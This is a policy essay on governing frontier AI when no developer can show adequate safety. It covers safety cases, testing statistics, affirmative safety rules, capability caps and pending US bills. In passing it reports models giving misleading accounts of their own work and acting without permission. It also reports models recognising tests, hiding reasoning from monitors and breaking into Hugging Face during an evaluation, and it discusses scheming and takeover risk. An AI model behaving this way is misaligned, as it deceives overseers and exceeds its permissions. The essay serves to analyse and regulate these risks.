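# Governance options if no AI developer can demonstrate adequate safety

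## What it means that safety cannot be shown

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many researchers and the companies themselves think these models could help people make biological weapons or could escape human control. One way to regulate them is an affirmative safety requirement, which forbids an activity until the developer shows that its risk is below a set level. Nuclear plant regulators already work in much this way.

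If a rule requires developers to show that their AI models are safe, no developer, however careful, may be able to comply for very capable models, because nobody yet knows how to produce the proof. Governments would then have to choose whether to refuse permission, cap the capability of models, approve them provisionally, allow release with the risk disclosed, make developers pay for safety research, or agree with other governments on a pause. How good each option looks depends on exactly what the developer has failed to do and whether more effort would fix it.

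### The safety case

The usual way to show that a system is safe is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other hazardous industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is a limit on harm. The paper's example is a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The scope specifies who may use the model, under which safeguards, and how much the model may improve before the developer has to write a new case. A list of good practices that the developer followed is not a safety case, because the developer has to argue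 that the outcome is safe.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the available arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the model is too weak to cause the harm, even if misused or misaligned. Developers support this by training the model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones and showing that it still fails them.
- Control: the model could cause the harm if left alone, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it.
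- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm despite the restrictions, but it won't, because it behaves as intended across the conditions it will meet.
- Deference: AI advisers that have proved at least as reliable as human experts judge the model to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models get stronger, and arguments from inability have already stopped working for some current models. They also rate sixteen concrete arguments on practicality, the confidence each could give, and how well each would hold up with very powerful systems, but none gets the top rating on all three.

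### "Shown to be unsafe" and "not shown to be safe"

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Maxwell Zeff of the Wall Street Journal, who reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had positive evidence of a defect, which counts against a model no matter who carries the burden of proof.

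An invented application illustrates the harder situation. A rule sets the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per year. A developer applies and submits all its evidence, but can defend only the claim that the risk is below 1 in 100. Nobody has caught the model doing anything dangerous, and the evidence fits a true risk of either 1 in a million or 1 in 150. The required assurance, the level of confidence in safety that the rule demands before the activity may go ahead, is a hundred times stricter than what the developer can support.

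When neither the regulator nor the developer can prove how risky a model is, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The model goes ahead if the regulator must prove that the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 before intervening, but the same model is held back if the developer must prove that the risk is lower. Buhl and colleagues describe the convention for safety cases as assuming that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. Under an affirmative safety requirement, "not shown to be safe" therefore has the same legal effect as "shown to be unsafe", although the two describe very different states of knowledge. Such a requirement will stop some harmless models, while putting the burden of proof on the regulator will let some dangerous ones through.

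### Why more testing does not close the gap

An obvious reply is that the developer should test more. How much more is a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose that each test either goes well or ends in the failure that worries the regulator, that the chance of failure p is the same every time, and that the results are independent of one another. The chance of n clean tests in a row is then (1 − p)^n. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would still have come up 5% of the time:

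(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

At 95% confidence, 300 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 support a rate below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the 30,000 to roughly 47,000, and requiring 99% confidence has about the same effect. The illustrative limit in Buhl and colleagues, 1 in 10 million, would take 30 million tests without a failure.

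Thirty thousand clean tests would not be enough, because the rule in the example limits risk per year, while p is risk per test. Suppose the model, once in use, handles a million tasks a year in which it could do grave harm (this number is also invented). To keep the risk for the whole year below 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster in each task has to be about 1 in 10 billion, and the rule of three then requires about 30 billion clean tests. Measured rates of much milder misbehaviour are far above even 1 in 10,000. In one of OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks for computer use, covered in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, GPT-6 Astra produced misaligned outcomes 3.4% of the time, down from 18.8% for an earlier model.

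Even 30 billion tests would cover only the situations that the testers thought to include. Clymer and colleagues point to inputs that are too rare to turn up in evaluation but common enough to turn up in use. They also note that users may collectively put more effort into breaking a model's safeguards than the evaluators did.

Other industries do not rely on testing alone to show that a product is safe. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made particular decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and that test flights are one step among many. They criticise current work on AI safety cases for arguing mostly from behaviour observed after the model is finished. The criticism is fair, but AI developers have less evidence besides testing than aircraft engineers, because they train a model on data instead of designing its parts,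 and nobody can yet translate the result into something an inspector could check line by line.

#### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent samples of how the model will behave in use. A model that can detect tests breaks that assumption. If it behaves well whenever it detects one, 30,000 clean results share a single cause and amount to something like one observation. They put a bound on the model's failure rate only under test.

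Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests. Such a model would pass every test, and so would a safe one. Since a clean record is equally likely either way, the reviewer's estimate should stay at 5% however many tests the model passes.

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra began to recognise when it was being watched and altered its explanations accordingly. In tests of whether it could evade oversight, it was less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning that people and tools were less able to tell what it was doing and why. OpenAI added, however, that the model still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes a November 2026 Axios report in which insiders said that some unreleased models had produced misleading explanations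 meant to satisfy human monitors. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The sources are anonymous, and the prediction is about models that do not exist yet.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarises OpenAI's training guidelines, under which developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which work must stop. These measures are sensible, but they depend on the developer noticing when a model recognises a test.

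Behaviour can also change after testing. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems in check, warns in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that an AI that starts with largely benign motivations can develop dangerous ones during use. The group expects this will soon stop companies from arguing convincingly that their models are not consistently working against them.

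### Greenblatt's forecast

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, considered a scenario in which, within four years, a company builds the first AI systems that outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He gave less than a 20% chance that the leading companies would then manage high-assurance safety cases, by which he meant something like showing that the total existential risk from a company, over its whole lifetime, is below 0.25%.

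Greenblatt's first reason is that a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can be stolen, and a thief need not keep any of the safeguards. He thinks a strong safety case would require security that could withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and he doubts that any company can achieve this within four years without severely hampering its own work.

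The second reason is scheming, where a model pursues its own goals while pretending to share its developers' aims. He considers scheming fairly likely to begin with and thinks current evaluations are too weak to rule it out. If all the evidence came back favourable, which he thought about 15% likely, he might lower his estimate to around 3%. Lowering it to 0.25% would take further evidence favouring safety by about 13 to 1. Control measures might provide some of that, but he saw a 40% chance that even a tenfold improvement from them would be infeasible for a company facing competition.

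Greenblatt estimated, on generous assumptions, that earlier AI systems could add about six years' worth of work on the missing research. But five of those years would come from systems already powerful enough to need safety cases of their own, at least to show that they were not sabotaging the research.

All of these figures are Greenblatt's own judgement, and he says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on a person's starting assumptions. Somebody who finds scheming far-fetched will need much less evidence to dismiss it. But he thinks that well-regarded colleagues two to four times more optimistic than he is would still not expect to rule it out with confidence. He also says it may be much easier to reach an 80% chance that a model is safe than to be very confident of its safety in 80% of cases. This matters for regulators because a developer could be probably right that its model is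 safe and still lack the evidence to satisfy a strict rule.

He also expected no company to stop on its own solely because it could not prove safety, since a pause long enough to produce the proof would last many years and leave the company unable to compete. In most circumstances, he did not want the more responsible companies to stop, because they could use their models to reduce the danger from others.

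A later survey of researchers who work on safety cases reached a similar conclusion. The survey was small, with two people answering by email and the other views taken from published work. It found that developers can already write rudimentary cases for some risks, particularly misuse, but that comprehensive cases for the most advanced systems are unlikely for at least four or five years. Joshua Clymer, who devised the fourfold scheme with his colleagues and was one of the two respondents, did not expect high assurance against extinction-level threats within five years, partly because developers cannot learn by repeated trial and error with systems capable of taking over.

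Clymer thought people could become more than 90% confident in the safety of a superintelligent system, and perhaps more than 95% confident with a couple of years of careful research. Developers would start with a system they trust on limited tasks, use it to help build a stronger one and check its safety, and repeat. This does not contradict Greenblatt, because 95% confidence still leaves a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, which is twenty times Greenblatt's limit and far above the limit in the invented application.

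### What has happened since

Greenblatt's four years run to January 2029, so the forecast is still open. Meanwhile, developers have begun to write documents that resemble safety cases. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The speaker in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* said that the report took six months and information from hundreds of people, and that it ran to sixty pages and covered nine representative routes to catastrophe. The usual combination of arguments from capability, alignment and control turned out to be inadequate for today's models. Anthropic's report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages and covers three kinds of threat, but only misalignment is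 treated formally in any depth, according to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*. This is serious work, but a regulator cannot check a verdict of "very low" against a limit of 1 in 10,000.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

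Events have tested Greenblatt's prediction about pausing a little. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). So companies do stop for lack of evidence as well as because of known faults. But OpenAI acted after its models had broken into another company's systems, and Greenblatt had allowed for short delays. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned delaying the company's next model by at least six weeks. Delays of weeks are far shorter than the many years Greenblatt thought a real proof would need. Anthropic has meanwhile abandoned its unilateral promise to slow or stop when it cannot give assurance, which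 is one of the complaints that thezvi reviews in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Expert opinion has not become more optimistic. Greenblatt had suggested judging risk by the estimates of researchers whom companies and governments respect, such as Paul Christiano. In November 2026 Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and easily as they could. He expects sensible policy to lower it, though not to a level he finds tolerable. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) conclude in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that no available remedy for models that cheat and deceive is reliable yet.

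Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He worries that an assessment may find no strong sign of danger when the danger is in fact high, and that reviewers under commercial pressure will then approve the model. Reviewers who did so would be mistaking "not shown to be unsafe" for "safe".

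### Where a regulator can act

A regulator can demand proof of safety before or during training, at internal deployment, and at release. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. OpenAI divides its own process into nearly the same stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

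The available evidence depends on the stage of development. Before training there is no model to test, so a developer can offer only forecasts and a description of its precautions. During training it can examine unfinished versions of the model, which may already be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Models can also be stolen at this stage. Westover objects to rules that apply only at deployment partly because a thief could take a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, from a company that never deployed it.

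Internal deployment is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see it. Clymer and colleagues include it among the decisions that need a safety case. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and would let the government block models it judges unsafe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the plan and the objections of people who want an outright ban.

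In the invented application, the effect of a refusal depends on when the regulator can act. If it can act only at release, the developer that could defend no claim stronger than "below 1 in 100" keeps the model after a refusal and may use it for its own research, including designing the next model.

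## Refusing permission until safety is shown

If a developer fails to show that its model is safe, a regulator can refuse permission until it does. Supporters say this needs no new principle, because governments already treat the builders of reactors and airliners this way.

### Why the developer should carry the burden

In the United States, a company needs a licence to run a nuclear plant, and a manufacturer needs a certificate for a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. In both cases the applicant must supply evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper that applies the same rule to AI, points out that American nuclear regulators expect applicants to show that a reactor design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Regulators often ask makers of infant cribs for proof of safety too.

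One argument for refusing permission until safety is shown is fairness. A company that builds a frontier model chooses the risk, collects the revenue and knows the model better than any outsider, while the public would bear most of the harm without having a choice. When evidence of safety is missing, either the company loses sales or the public carries a risk that nobody has measured. Supporters think the company should lose the sales, since it can do the most to produce the evidence.

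Wrongly approving a model can also be harder to correct than wrongly refusing one. A regulator that refuses a harmless model can reverse its decision a year later, though the public loses the benefits the model would have provided in the meantime. Withdrawing approval would not undo a pandemic that a model had already helped someone start, or restore control over a model that had escaped it.

Ignorance about a system is also a danger. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Gas had eroded the shuttle's seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, but Feynman argued that past luck guaranteed nothing about the next flight unless engineers fully understood the fault. Likewise, a year without an accident does not guarantee that a model is safe if nobody can explain why there were none.

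A rule that applies to every developer also addresses the competitive pressure that, in Greenblatt's forecast, keeps any single company from stopping. If the law stops all developers at the same point, no company loses its position by stopping, at least relative to others the law can reach.

One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that AI regulators would be choosing a numerical safety goal without a long operating record or any engineering rules that people trust. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out its numerical safety goals in 1983, when American commercial reactors had already run for about 25 years. Before that, regulators licensed plants mainly by checking them against engineering rules.

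### The affirmative safety proposal

Under the proposal in *Affirmative safety*, the regulator starts by listing the kinds of harm it wants to prevent and choosing an acceptable probability for each. The paper offers these limits purely as illustrations:

| Highest acceptable risk | Kinds of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; major cyberattacks; widespread loss of control over AI; other major threats to national security |
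| 1 in 10,000 | Misinformation that threatens national security or democracy; widespread increases in discrimination |
| 1 in 1,000 | Unprecedented concentration of power; an unexpected economic shock |

The paper does not say whether the limits apply per year, per model or per company. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 per company per year, ten companies that each only just met it would together create a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is the whole allowance in the invented application.

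The developer then has to show that the way it builds and deploys its models keeps every risk below its limit. The paper describes three kinds of technical evidence:

- Behavioural evidence comes from what the model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice trains a model on a task by giving it feedback. An expert then checks whether the model learned the task or merely learned to give answers that a novice would believe.
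- Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. Testers could give a developer 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, an unknown number of which disregard instructions when they infer that nobody is paying attention. The developer would have to pick out the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings alone.
- Developmental evidence comes from the training method. Ideally, a developer would use a method that carries a mathematical guarantee about the behaviour of whatever model comes out of it.

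The test with 100 models would help with models that recognise tests, because it does not rely on their behaviour.

Developers would also submit evidence about themselves, showing that their models are hard to steal and that they have emergency plans for alerting the government and shutting a system down. They might have to pass an assessment of their safety culture like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out at nuclear plants, where outside experts watch operations and interview staff.

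A regulator would weigh all this and decide whether the developer had the risks under control. The paper contrasts this with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. But the framework does advise developers facing catastrophic risks to stop in a safe manner until they can manage them. *Affirmative safety* would in effect make this advice compulsory and add numerical limits on risk.

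But much of the evidence on the list did not exist in 2024, by the paper's own account. Research on the internal workings of models had produced nothing that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. No known method could guarantee that a powerful model would report its beliefs accurately, and researchers had few formal guarantees for frontier systems. In late 2026, Christiano and Wiblin concluded that no remedy for models that cheat and deceive was reliable yet, which suggests that the most important gap remains. A developer that applied today would have to rely mainly on behavioural tests and evidence about its own organisation.

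### How the requirement becomes a moratorium

If the regulator enforces the limits and no developer can meet them, the result is a de facto moratorium, a halt that no law has ordered. It differs from an outright ban because any developer can end it for its own model by producing the evidence. What it halts depends on where the regulator can refuse:

| Where the rule applies | What a refusal stops | What can continue |
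|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training run, so the model never exists | Use of existing models and training of weaker ones |
| During training | Further training of the unfinished model | Storage of the unfinished model, which thieves could still steal |
| Internal deployment | Employees' use of the model, including its use to design a successor | Safety testing of the model, if the rule exempts it |
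| Release | Sales and public access | All use inside the company |

Refusing permission earlier prevents more harm, but developers have the least evidence to offer at that stage. A strict rule applied before training therefore comes closest to a ban.

Existing models would stay in use unless the rule covered them too. They can become more dangerous after approval if a company connects them to new systems, so a regulator that never looked at them again would miss some of the risk. Developers could also go on training models too weak to need permission. (A government could make that line the whole policy and simply cap capability.)

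Safety research could continue on permitted models. However, some of the worst behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, and researchers would have to run those models to study it. A rule could exempt testing, but the regulator would have to define testing narrowly, because an experiment that explains how a model works can also help its developer build a better one.

### Approving training runs in advance

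A government could reach a rule on training gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts by requiring developers to tell the government about planned training runs above a set amount of computing. The usual threshold was 10^26 operations. Governments use computing as a stand-in for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after it is trained.

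As models grew more capable, the duty to notify would become a duty to submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case, covering the model's expected abilities, its security and the testing plans. Independent assessors would comment on it. Eventually each run would need the regulator's approval, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. If the developer could not assure the regulator that the risk was low enough, the run would not go ahead.

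Belfield adds a similar check at release, where the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before giving permission. To catch secret training runs, auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports on chip use. Companies would have a strong reason to comply, because only developers that accepted oversight could get enough advanced chips for frontier training. The burden would fall on a few companies, each with only one or two frontier training runs a year.

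Belfield expects each step to create pressure for the next, but the United States has so far moved the other way. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of very large training runs, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The sequence also has a big jump in the middle, since notification requires some paperwork from a company while a refusal could block a whole generation of its models.

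### Safety cases inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual task. She takes no position on whether it should. Her proposal puts four checkpoints in the life of each model:

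1. Before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data.
2. After pre-training, before the further training that shapes how the model behaves.
3. Before internal deployment, which the project could allow for some purposes and forbid for others.
4. Before each grant of new access to systems, data or computing power.

At every checkpoint the technical staff would have to present a safety case to a board of experts, and the project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse is explicit that the project would stop if the system is unsafe or if nobody yet knows how to make the case. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary, because full safety cases are not yet possible for models much stronger than today's and may still be impossible when somebody could train such models.

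A single government project has an advantage over a market because no rival American company could gain from ignoring the limits. But the government would be judging its own work while fearing that another country might succeed first. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that this fear could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive. As a safeguard, she proposes that Congress give the board binding legal authority, but this would work only as long as Congress and the president did not interfere with the board.

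### Objections and replies

#### Nobody may ever pass

Greenblatt's forecast and Westover's doubts suggest that it may be years before any developer reaches the required assurance. Critics can fairly object that a test nobody passes is in effect a ban, and that legislators who want a ban should vote for one openly.

Supporters reply that not knowing whether a model will cause a catastrophe is a reason to hold it back. This argument is good when the possible harm is extinction and the refusal is temporary. It is weaker when the limit is arbitrary. Nobody derived the 1 in 100,000 limit in *Affirmative safety* by comparing costs and benefits, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 would lead to different decisions. Supporters also hope that a strict rule will push companies to invent the missing methods for showing safety. How plausible that is depends on how earlier technology-forcing laws worked out.

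#### The work may move abroad

If a country refuses permission, development may continue elsewhere under looser rules. Amodei gives this as one reason for opposing a pause. Common Dreams reports that he argues authoritarian states must not be allowed to build the technology first.

The reach of the rule depends on whether it applies to release or training. A rule on release covers anyone who sells in the country, wherever the training took place, so a company that wants American customers can't avoid it by moving abroad. A rule on training covers only training runs within the government's power. Belfield would extend that power through the chip supply. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified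 rules on frontier AI could not import the best chips.

This could work if governments wanted it to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build. He also says the plan would be much less effective if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing, or across many scattered sites.

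#### The regulator has too much discretion

No instrument measures the probability of catastrophe, so officials would have to judge arguments, and two competent reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same safety case. That discretion could let a regulator favour some companies or punish others. The regulator could also drift towards approval, as Westover worries. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has a related complaint about AI companies that offer to help write the rules. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying, "No to them writing the regulations."

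Published limits, a fixed list of acceptable evidence and a right of appeal would narrow the regulator's discretion. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes negotiations over a bill under which companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Judges can check that a regulator followed its own procedure and gave reasons, but they would lack the same evidence as the regulator, so the outcome would again depend on who had to prove what.

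#### Careful and careless developers get the same answer

Suppose one company spends years on safety research and another does none. If neither can justify a claim that its risk is below 1 in 10,000, the regulator refuses both, and the careful company gains nothing from its work. This is a weakness of a rule about outcomes when the science is immature. The organisational evidence described in *Affirmative safety* would let a regulator tell the companies apart, but good security and a healthy safety culture cannot by themselves justify lowering a risk estimate from below 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000.

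Unlike a refusal of permission, liability can distinguish careful developers from careless ones. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents if they knew or should have known of the danger and failed to install reasonable safeguards. A careful company would have a defence. But liability mostly applies after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Supporters of affirmative safety can reasonably answer that their rule exists to prevent disasters, and that rewarding effort should be left to other laws.

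### Attempts to forbid risky releases

American legislators have tried a milder rule, which forbids deployment if the risk is unreasonable. In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have barred developers from releasing a very large model, or using it themselves except to train and evaluate it, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

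California enacted a narrower law the following year. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the California law and that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through AI conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, but only after lawmakers had reportedly agreed to change it in the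 new year, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended RAISE Act appears to have dropped the prohibition. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the amendment brought the Act closer to California's law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists the remaining duties, which do not include a ban on deployment. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws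 about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The original prohibition would have let the developer judge for itself whether a risk was unreasonable, leaving the state to prove otherwise in court. This was much weaker than the affirmative safety requirement in *Affirmative safety*, but industry resistance and two governors' objections were still enough to defeat it.

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems, and would forbid developers to deploy such a system unless they took part and provided the information the programme requested. A developer could therefore lose permission by refusing evaluation, but the bill sets no level of risk that it must meet. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*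 (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election.

### Where Congress stands in late 2026

Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says the draft would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. According to Reuters, the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and sent in government auditors. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety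 talks stall out in Senate*).

Several other bills are still pending. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The government would still bear the burden of proof. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns after serious incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Act covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. It would therefore seem to exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

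Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make refusal the default. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks.

Amodei's proposal of 30 November includes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models. As written, this comes close to an affirmative safety requirement. But Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and the thresholds would cause a pause if no company could meet them. He has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that is a different condition from being unable to prove its models safe.

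A federal law that refuses permission until developers prove safety looks very unlikely before the next president takes office in 2029, unless a disaster changes the politics. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and suggested he would not sign new rules. To override his veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, so a law on testing or emergency powers is conceivable.

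### What happens to the example application

Under an affirmative safety requirement, the regulator refuses permission to the developer that can defend only "below 1 in 100". If the rule covers internal deployment, employees cannot use the model to design its successor. The company can keep selling its older models and can apply again when it has better evidence or a plan for much more limited use. A regulator willing to accept less evidence for a limited period could instead grant provisional approval.

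The same company could probably release its model under most of the American measures described here. It could comply with New York's final law by publishing its framework and reports. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require it to submit to evaluation, and the Senate draft would require it to show that it had taken reasonable precautions. To stop it under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The evidence would not support that finding, because it is consistent with a true risk of 1 in a million as well as 1 in 150.

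## Capping capability where models are still too weak to cause catastrophe

The easiest argument for a model's safety is the inability argument, that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. A legal cap on capability would allow models up to the level where developers can still make this argument convincingly, and forbid anything stronger. A developer whose model is below the cap would not have to prove that the model is aligned.

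### The case for a cap

The argument that a model is too weak to cause catastrophe does not depend on facts that nobody can yet check. A developer that relies on monitoring has to show that its monitors catch dangerous acts and stay switched on. One that relies on the model's good behaviour has to rule out scheming, and Greenblatt thought current evaluations were too weak to do that. A model that can't help anyone make a virus is safe in that respect whatever its aims. It is also fairly safe if stolen, because the thief would have to train it much further to make it dangerous.

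A cap is also easier to administer than a limit on probability. In the invented application, the regulator has to decide whether the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. Under a cap, it has to decide whether the model can do particular things, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, which testers can at least try to get it to do. Companies could keep selling models below the cap, and researchers could keep studying them.

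A cap stops harmless strong models along with dangerous ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to bring great gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and a cap would postpone any of those gains that need stronger models. The same ability is often both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the attackers who exploit them.

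A cap could rise over time or be permanent. A rising cap is one way to pace development, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Common Dreams reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would temporarily pause advanced development and permanently ban any AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities.

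### What OpenAI and Amodei proposed

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreement to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. On 30 November 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a new proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*.

Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The criteria at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have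 grown more capable.

Amodei proposed his five principles for legislation on the same day. Under the fifth, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), authorities could block training or deployment of a model whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safeguards and security. OpenAI proposes a standard for developers to agree on, while Amodei wants a federal law that states could strengthen. He argues that if even one company backs out of a voluntary commitment, the public is at risk.

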